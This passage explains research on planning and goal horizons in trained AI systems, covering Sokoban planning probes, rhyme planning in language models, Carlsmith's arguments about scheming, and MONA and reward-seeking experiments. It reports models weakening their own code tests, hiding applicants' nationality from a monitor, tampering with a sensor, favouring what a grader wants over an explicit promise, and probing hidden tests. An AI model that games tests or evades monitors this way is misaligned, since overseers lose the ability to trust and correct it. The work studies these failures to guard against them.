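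The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network started with a direct route and replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves.

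A network could contain such a map without using it. To test whether this one did, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long path for a box to reach its target. Left alone, the network chose the short path. They then altered its internal activity so that squares on the short path meant "never" and the first square of the long path pointed the long way. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long path, depending on which of its three layers they altered. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size.

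| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, using the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, at random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, using the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, at random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random changes varied widely, so the smaller differences are somewhat uncertain. But the results for the third layer are hard to explain unless the network was using its plan. The network also began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes began to detect plans.

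Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a Sokoban network makes its plans. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each represent pushing a box in one direction. Connections between these channels extend a route from one square to the next. The network puts negative values at obstacles, and these spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so another route can replace it.

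These networks plan imperfectly, and some of the plans Bush and colleagues found were missing an arrow. The network's memory also has the same grid layout as the board, which probably makes routes easier to represent. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic system can learn to plan in a generic environment.

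Training on reward can produce a system that works out its future moves, even though nobody built in a procedure for doing so. It can plan well beyond the next move. The arrows do not show what the network wants for its own sake, if it wants anything.

### How later words shape earlier computation

Language models first learn from existing text. At each point in a passage, the model estimates how likely each possible *token* (a word or part of a word) is to come next, and training adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability.

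Training a model to predict the next token also rewards computation that helps it predict later ones. When a model processes the fifth token of a passage, it stores the results and can use them again at the twelfth. If different results at the fifth token would have improved the prediction at the twelfth, training changes the earlier computation.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, express this by splitting the total adjustment into parts:

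∇*ℓ* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ*≥*ᵢ* ∇*ᵢℓⱼ*

Here ∇*ᵢℓⱼ* is the part of the gradient that changes the computation at position *i* because of the error at position *j*. The change improves the model's prediction at position *i* when *j* equals *i*, and a later prediction when *j* is greater than *i*. The training horizon for a computation can therefore extend to the end of the passage.

Models may still make little use of this. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an earlier computation can help later. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useless now but will help later. In *breadcrumbs*, what the model computes for the present happens to help later too. To separate the two, the researchers trained some models normally and others with all the parts in which *j* is greater than *i* removed, which they call *myopic* training.

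The first experiment used an invented task that rewards preparation. The model receives a random number at each position. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but occasionally it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. Normally trained models computed each sine as soon as the number arrived, even when the sum came up only one time in a hundred and about nine in ten of the sines were never needed. Their error, adjusted for how often the sum came up, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had errors from 0.97 to 1.26, and always answering zero would have given 1.26.

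With ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained small models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and measured their error in predicting the next token. The normal model scored 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a model that could use nothing from earlier positions 5.33. So the myopic model kept most of the benefit of context without learning to prepare for later tokens, evidently because what it computed to predict each token was also useful for predicting later ones.

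In a second set of models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, preparation mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training these models in the two ways after they had already been trained normally, so the comparison is less controlled. The models are also all very small by current standards. The experiments show that training can teach a model to prepare for later words, but not how much today's largest models do so.

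### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for preparation, because a writer who waits until the last word to think of a rhyme may find that nothing fits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

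The Anthropic researchers looked for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for recognizable concepts. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal.

When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model led up to "habit" instead, with different words before it. They could also make it end the line with "green", which does not rhyme. In this couplet, the change worked only if they made it at the line break. When they added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. In a poem about a pile of books, for example, it wrote about shelves "vibrant and green".

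This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a word well before writing it and uses that choice to decide what comes before it. It may not do so often, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. They say that the method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are ones where it succeeded.

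### Rhymes in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat this experiment because the model is not public. In 2026 three groups reported similar tests on models that anyone can download, and the groups disagree about how common such planning is.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another. They then added this difference to the model's activity at a single point near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line used the new rhyme about as often as the model's second lines normally rhymed.

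The words before the rhyme changed too. To check whether those words led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model fill in the last word again. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. When they used questions instead of poems, they could make models switch between "a" and "an" by changing which noun was coming. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

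In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They too tested "a" and "an", using sentences such as one that describes someone who handles financial records and should end in "an accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Removing features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made it more likely.

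In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme that the larger models used, but the words the models then wrote before the new rhyme led to it no better than the original words did. They report that a model usually writes most of the second line with little planning and, near the end, uses the first line to identify the rhyme. The largest models sometimes planned a short phrase, though, such as "in the night".

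The two groups may disagree partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while they compared the two sets of words. That push may have been strong enough to hide a small benefit from the new words. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line, so their test could detect a weaker effect. But a weak effect is not much evidence that a model works out a whole line from its ending.

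The plan's location also matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B regularly changed its rhyme, doing so up to 63 per cent of the time. They traced most of this effect to five of the model's *attention heads*, which carry information from one position to another.

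The other models had information about the rhyme at the line break but barely used it, relying instead on the last word of the first line. If that word is "fright", changing the model's record of it will change what the model rhymes with later, even if the model had not planned the rhyme beforehand. Most of the models that Maar and colleagues tested also responded much better to changes at the last word than at the line break, so these results do not show that every model has a rhyme ready when it starts a line. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems for the replacement test, though the difference between Gemma and the rest was large.

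How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in text generated from a formal grammar, a model's early computation mostly contained information about the next few tokens. When the task was to find a long path, the early computation contained much more information about later steps.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why predicting text may give models only a weak incentive to plan. During this training, the model always continues from the words in the text, even if it would have written something else. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an". In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words and has to deal with its mistakes, as the Sokoban player does after a bad push. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect this training to create more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that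 models further trained to follow instructions planned better, which fits this suggestion but does not test it directly.

All these studies concern planning that a model does not write down. A model that writes out its reasoning can also plan in words, and may plan much further ahead that way.

### Where learned estimates fail

A value estimate summarizes past experience, so it can be badly wrong after something changes. Suppose a system has learned the four-move route perfectly, and someone blocks the way after the second move, ending the run there with no reward. With a learning rate of 1, the first failure lowers only the estimate for the state where the route is blocked. The estimate at the start remains 7.29, so the system sets out again. It makes three failed trips before it goes back to taking the 3, because lower estimates also spread back only one state per run. A system that could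 work through the route in advance would need only one failed trip.

Choosing the highest estimate can also introduce error. Suppose ten moves are each worth 5, but the system's estimates are off by random amounts of up to 1 in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 5.8 on average, so the system will usually overestimate the value of the move it chooses. The Bellman equation uses the highest value at each state, so this error can spread back to earlier states.

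Most systems also meet situations they have never seen. Sokoban has too many possible boards for a network to learn each one separately, so it has to judge a new board by its resemblance to familiar ones. If the resemblance is misleading, the network may give a hopeless position a high value. During training, trying the position would eventually correct the estimate, but a system that has stopped learning will keep making the same mistake.

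Planning can help here because a system may be able to combine familiar moves in new ways. Bush and colleagues give examples of their network making plans on boards unlike those in its training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared and disappeared. Because these are individual examples, they do not show how reliably the network copes with unfamiliar boards. A plan can also fail if the system has learned the wrong consequences for a move.

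Some later effects never enter the estimates. In the four-move task, the episode ends when the system gets the reward of 10, and the return includes nothing after that. If taking the 10 made tomorrow's task impossible, today's estimate would still be 7.29.

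## Whether training on near-term signals produces long-term goals

A system's *training horizon* is the span within which the results of an action can change what the system learns. If the system does something today that damages tomorrow's task, and the damage falls beyond this horizon, the system can't learn from it. The training horizon is a property of the training process, whereas the planning and goal horizons are properties of the trained system.

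In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines training a system to get as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The training horizon is ten minutes, but the system's planning horizon may be only a few seconds if it always walks to the nearest coin. Its goal horizon is harder to determine. It might want as many coins as possible in the ten minutes or as many as possible ever, and it will get the same reward with either goal if both lead to the same behavior during training.

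Training can favour one goal over the other only when they lead to different actions within the ten minutes. Suppose the system can either pick up 12 coins, or pick up 6 and spend the rest of its time building a machine that will collect thousands more next week. If it wants coins within the ten minutes, it picks up 12, but if it wants coins for ever, it builds the machine and scores 6, and training makes it less likely to build the machine again. When there is no machine to build, the system scores 12 with either goal.

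### Where an episode ends

Carlsmith uses the term *intuitive episode* for what people usually call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. He contrasts it with the *incentivized episode*, the stretch of time over which training directly pushes a system to care about results. Most training works by gradient descent, which changes a network in many small steps, each meant to raise its reward. The incentivized episode ends when the results of an action stop affecting those steps, and its length is the training horizon. If a training run lasts from January to July, the horizon can't be longer than six months, and it is usually much shorter.

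Carlsmith points out that training also gives a language model an incentive to use its early computation to help with later words. Someone who thinks of each predicted word as an episode might miss this incentive. Wu and colleagues found, however, that small models trained on ordinary text seem to do little to prepare for later words.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can each day either take 1 unit of reward or give 10 units to whichever agent acts the next day. Over a hundred days, an agent that always takes collects 100 units, while one that always gives collects 990. Yet training may not teach a system to give, even when that same system would receive the gifts.

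Whether training on near-term signals produces long-term goals depends on how the learning algorithm assigns credit. Suppose an agent's gift on Monday leads to 10 units of reward on Tuesday. If the algorithm credits each action only with the same day's reward, those 10 units reinforce whatever the agent did on Tuesday, not the gift. Carlsmith thinks, with some hesitation, that many common methods can work this way, and that this may well be the default.

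### Learners that should ignore tomorrow

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests several algorithms on a similar game. At each step an agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before it.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
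| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by half a point, but cooperating increases the next reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −½ for one that always defects. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the immediate reward should have counted and the agents should have defected.

With an ordinary learning algorithm, the agents nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many agents learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Population-based training compares agents partly by rewards that their own earlier cooperation made possible, so it can favour actions that the ordinary algorithm would discourage.

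Cooperation appeared even when the researchers compared the agents after every step, which seems too soon for it to help. Their explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago too, so it is already benefiting from that when the comparison happens.

Another algorithm, Q-learning, which chooses actions using a value estimate for each one, sometimes cooperated even without a population. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and in another set of five, which Carlsmith reprints, two runs did much the same. An agent that has been defecting for a while gets −½ each time it defects again, while one that has been cooperating for a while gets 0 each time it cooperates again. The value estimate for each action therefore includes some of the effect of the action before it.

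These agents served their later interests, but it would be a stretch to say that they wanted to. In the version with the ordinary algorithm, the entire policy was one adjustable number that set the chance of defecting, and a single number can hardly represent the future. The experiments do show that a training horizon can be longer than its designers intend.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that tries to predict which kind of article each reader will click. The system can improve its predictions by learning readers' tastes or by changing the readers until they are easier to predict. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions improve faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the result is about what selection can exploit, not how easily real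 readers change.

The experimenters tried to remove the incentive by rotating agents among copies of the same environment, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its original level, though it still reached 20 per cent in some small populations. Rotation didn't work well in the news simulation.

Developers also run slower selection processes. A company that tries five models for a month and keeps the most profitable one is selecting for results over the whole month, even if each model learned only from single conversations. Carlsmith notes that this kind of selection may be much weaker than gradient descent. Choosing one model out of five can shape a model in far less detail than millions of small adjustments can.

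### Goals without a time limit

Carlsmith thinks the basic argument for expecting long-term goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A system that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, and it has no obvious reason to stop wanting this when the five minutes end. People often keep wanting things in the same way. A woman who hasn't finished her crossword when her train arrives may still want to know the answer to seven down. Training would have to add a time limit to the goal, and there is no direct pressure to add one if it never affects the reward.

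But a goal with no explicit time limit can still be short-lived. Carlsmith's example is a system that cares only that its answer is honest. Once it has given an honest answer, it has nothing left to pursue. So the argument is stronger for systems that learn to want some state of the world than for systems that learn to want their actions to have a certain quality, such as honesty. Nobody knows which kind of goal training usually produces, or whether it produces goals that definite.

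A system might also measure time in its own units, such as moves or mouse clicks. One that learned to finish within a hundred clicks could do so in a minute of simulation but might need a week in a real office. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty favours goals that outlast the episode, because a limit on clicks isn't a limit on days. He seems right about goals that extend a week past the episode, but the argument lends less support to goals about the next century, since a hundred clicks would rarely take that long.

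A system might also start with a jumble of habits and impulses and later work out what it "really" wants. Some people have come to care about the very distant future by reflecting on ethics, though evolution can't have selected anyone for effects a trillion years away. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight, because many people do difficult work without ever reflecting in this way, and those who do reflect often go on caring mostly about the near future.

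### What training discourages

By definition, training never directly rewards results beyond its horizon, and it penalizes a system for pursuing them whenever this lowers its score. In Carlsmith's example, the system with the maths problem might spend its five minutes writing a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. The system would score nothing, even if the letter made an eventual solution more likely, so training would discourage it from writing such letters.

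Engineers can also test for long-term goals. They can repeatedly offer the coin collector its machine and, whenever it gives up coins now for more later, train it not to. Even without such tests, a system that puts effort into the distant future has less left for raising its score.

Defenders of the first argument can reply that training is rarely so thorough. A long-term goal may reduce reward too little for training to remove it, and engineers may not think of the situations that would reveal it. The test that would have exposed the goal also stops working once the system understands that it is in training and that building the machine would lead to changes in its goal. The system can then pick up 12 coins now and build the machine after training has ended.

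This reply has its own weakness, because it holds only if the system already has a long-term goal when it begins to understand its situation, or acquires one later. Early testing could remove such a goal while the tests still work. Carlsmith sees this as a reason for optimism but doubts that anyone can be sure the testing was enough.

Training might extend a goal *because* the longer version leads to better behavior. Suppose a system wants to satisfy its curiosity within each episode, and this distracts it from its work. If it instead wanted to satisfy its curiosity over the next thousand years, it might work hard now to protect that goal from change, and its score would rise. But gradient descent makes only small changes, and each one generally has to raise the reward. Making the system curious about the next hour instead of the next ten minutes would probably not make it work any harder.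 Carlsmith draws a comparison with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. It is hard to imagine any tiny change to his brain that would make him care mainly about the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the possibility out, though, because people have had similar intuitions that eyes couldn't evolve, and they were wrong.

So training on near-term rewards is compatible with long-term goals, but these arguments give only modest reason to expect such goals to arise unless developers try to produce them. It may matter more that many developers will want their systems to have long-term goals.

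### Rewarding what looks good for the long run

A company that wants a system to increase next year's profit doesn't have time to train it on many year-long episodes. It could have a manager judge each action immediately by how likely it seems to increase next year's profit, and reward the system accordingly. Carlsmith points out that this reward doesn't depend on the actual profit. If the manager loves an advertising campaign that later fails, the system has already been rewarded, and the failure doesn't change it. If this training did produce a system that wants profit next year, its goal would lie beyond the training horizon.

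Training might just as well produce a system that wants the manager's approval as one that wants profit. As long as the manager is a good judge and hard to fool, both systems will do much the same things. The one that wants profit may even do slightly better, because it doesn't spend time thinking about the manager. If the manager is easy to fool, the system that wants approval has the advantage.

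A forecast is also less precise than a result. A manager may foresee that a plan would make the company successful in three years but not that it would also poison a river. Training could therefore instil a different long-term goal from the one the company intended, and nobody would notice the difference in time to correct it.

Longer episodes are another option. If a system learns from results up to a month later, training still doesn't directly push it toward goals beyond that month. Carlsmith suspects that the system would be somewhat more likely to develop longer-term goals, because it would get more practice thinking about distant consequences. He admits that part of this is a hazy intuition he can't justify.

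Even efforts to make systems safe can push them toward goals about the distant future. Carlsmith observes that a company wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. But a model can refuse because it has learned not to help with bombs, without considering the delay.

Developers could often get long-term results from systems that have no long-term goals. Suppose a man wants to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year. He can't think of a plan, but he can recognize a good next step. A system that wants only his approval for each step could lead him to the money, even though only he has a long-term goal. Carlsmith thinks much research on AI safety could work this way, through short experiments and checks of code. He also warns that some steps may be too hard for anyone to judge, developers may be unable to keep a system's goals short-term,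 and rivals may get more out of systems that pursue long-term goals directly.

### An overseer who looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that divides the work in this way. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training teaches the system to choose each action *a* in a situation *s* so as to maximize

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

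Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An action gets no credit for rewards that arrive after later actions. The method is a form of shaping, but the training horizon is a single step, so any foresight rewarded in training has to come from the overseer.

Giving an action no credit for later rewards is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through a series of actions that its designers would not want. For example, an early action might weaken the evaluation of a later one. If the early action gets no credit for the later reward, training doesn't encourage the combination.

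In the first experiment, a language model wrote code and part of the evaluation of that code. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to make the evaluation too easy. The model's measured score rose, but it did badly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, the model got a lower measured score but wrote better code. The researchers ran each method ten times.

In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten version. In the invented data, the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality in a disguised form that a monitor didn't catch, and it scored higher than it could have without that information. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.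 Changing only the nationality on an application affected the ordinary model's decisions but not the MONA model's.

The third test was a simple game in which a system could interfere with a sensor and collect the same reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the data the original team released and adds an experiment with an overseer that learned to judge actions from examples.

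| Training | Unwanted strategy | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a small pilot, so it is weak evidence that safety greatly reduces performance. That system trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original ones trained for about a million. It mostly failed at the task, so we also can't tell much about whether it would have cheated once it got better.

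Even with plenty of training, a system can't learn a good strategy through MONA if its overseer doesn't see the point of the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which top players thought was a blunder until after the game. MONA would probably never have taught that move. In theory, this limitation disappears if the overseer's estimates are perfect. If the estimates instead correctly describe how things would go with an expert in charge, the system does at least as well as the expert. Because the harm from today's systems is limited, the researchers don't recommend accepting this limitation yet.

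The overseer must also forecast outcomes rather than wait to see what happens. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the estimate. The disguised information reappeared because the system learned to influence the copy.

MONA limits what training encourages, but it doesn't show what a system wants. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model might pursue long-term schemes for reasons unrelated to this training, for instance because developers have given it a character that would. Their experiments measured what the systems did, so a system that wanted to keep collecting coins forever but had no way to get more would have passed.

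### Reward as a cause and as a goal

Much of this argument assumes that a system might want approval or reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it need not want either, because training on reward strengthens whatever computation led to the reward, and that computation may not involve any idea of reward. Reward is therefore a cause of the system's motives, whether or not it is also their object.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept Turner's point and illustrate it with a well-known case. Designers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right, which usually got it the coin in training, but it did not learn to want either the coin or the reward.

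Newer language models know a good deal about how companies train them, so they can represent the program that grades their work. To test whether this knowledge affects the models' behavior, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents each. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then received the same tasks. They should follow the leaders' preference if they do what their developers want, and the grader's if they seek reward.

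They first tried this on models they had trained to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party every time in a test with short programming tasks. They then used it on versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different points in training and without the usual safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent.

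The gap grew from 16 points to 78, which is strong evidence that training had made the model more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. Averages over 14 coding tests showed the same trend, though it was stronger in some tests than in others. Training a different model to cheat on tests also raised its tendency to side with the grader, from 33 points to 86.

Højmark and colleagues also cite less direct evidence from Anthropic's reports. A monitor found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one, but in only about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Awareness of a grader also doesn't establish that the model was pursuing its approval. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, which is better evidence that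 the model was using that representation.

Turner's claim is consistent with this evidence, because he said only that reward need not become a system's goal. The early version of o3 shows that a model can go through a good deal of training without developing much of a goal to satisfy the grader, but the late version shows that this may change with further training.

It is unclear how far ahead such a model's goals extend. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid changes to its goals. The first model's goals may extend only to the end of the task, while the second's may extend for years. Just as a pill that removed the longing would separate a desire for relief from a desire for children, a grader that could no longer affect anything might separate these two models, because one that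 wanted a high score only as a means would have no reason to seek it from that grader.

### Long tasks and distant goals

Systems can now work on much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, but this does not necessarily mean that they want more distant things. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. This length has grown from minutes to hours.

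This measures the length of the tasks that a model completes, not how remote its goals are. A bricklayer, for example, can spend all week on a wall just to earn Friday's wages. A long task does not require a long memory either. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can carry out a task with many steps while attending to only a little text at a time, if the software around it keeps summaries.

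Some tests focus on delay rather than length. *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts a model in charge of a simulated company, where it has to set prices, develop products and make investments that pay back only much later. The test measures how far ahead the model plans, since a model that does well must take account of distant results but may do so only to get a good score when the simulation ends.

Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. The model may have been acting over several steps to reach a near-term goal.

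### Asking models about money now or later

Researchers have also given language models the kind of choice that psychologists give people. In *EconEvals* (2025), models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. With a one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted a lower interest rate for waiting than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and chose more consistently. Since the money is for the user, this tests a model's advice more than its own desires.

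*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models discounted future rewards three to eight times less steeply than people. Their hyperbolic discount rate, *k*, was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in a hundred days is worth at least $66 today to the models and about $43 to a person.

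This apparent patience was unstable. Asking the models to reason step by step made one with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't follow the usual human pattern of being more willing to wait when the reward for waiting is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. A single discount rate may therefore describe little beyond a model's answers to one questionnaire.

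The answers may also be copies of what people say. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner, then wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated what a typical person would choose. This explanation is plausible, but a model's account of how it reached an answer isn't very reliable evidence either.

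Some evidence suggests that these choices depend on specific activity inside a model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found activity in one small model that distinguished short time spans from long ones. Pushing this activity in one direction made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher, and pushing it the other way made short-term answers more likely.

The same researchers tested whether models could take a deadline into account when choosing. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. In some versions the money was needed within one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The small model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only some of the most capable chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. A model that fails this test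 may have no stable preference about time for the other questionnaires to measure.

These models also give up nothing by choosing the money in five years over $100 today. A person who made that choice would have to do without the $100, but a model's run ends when it has answered.
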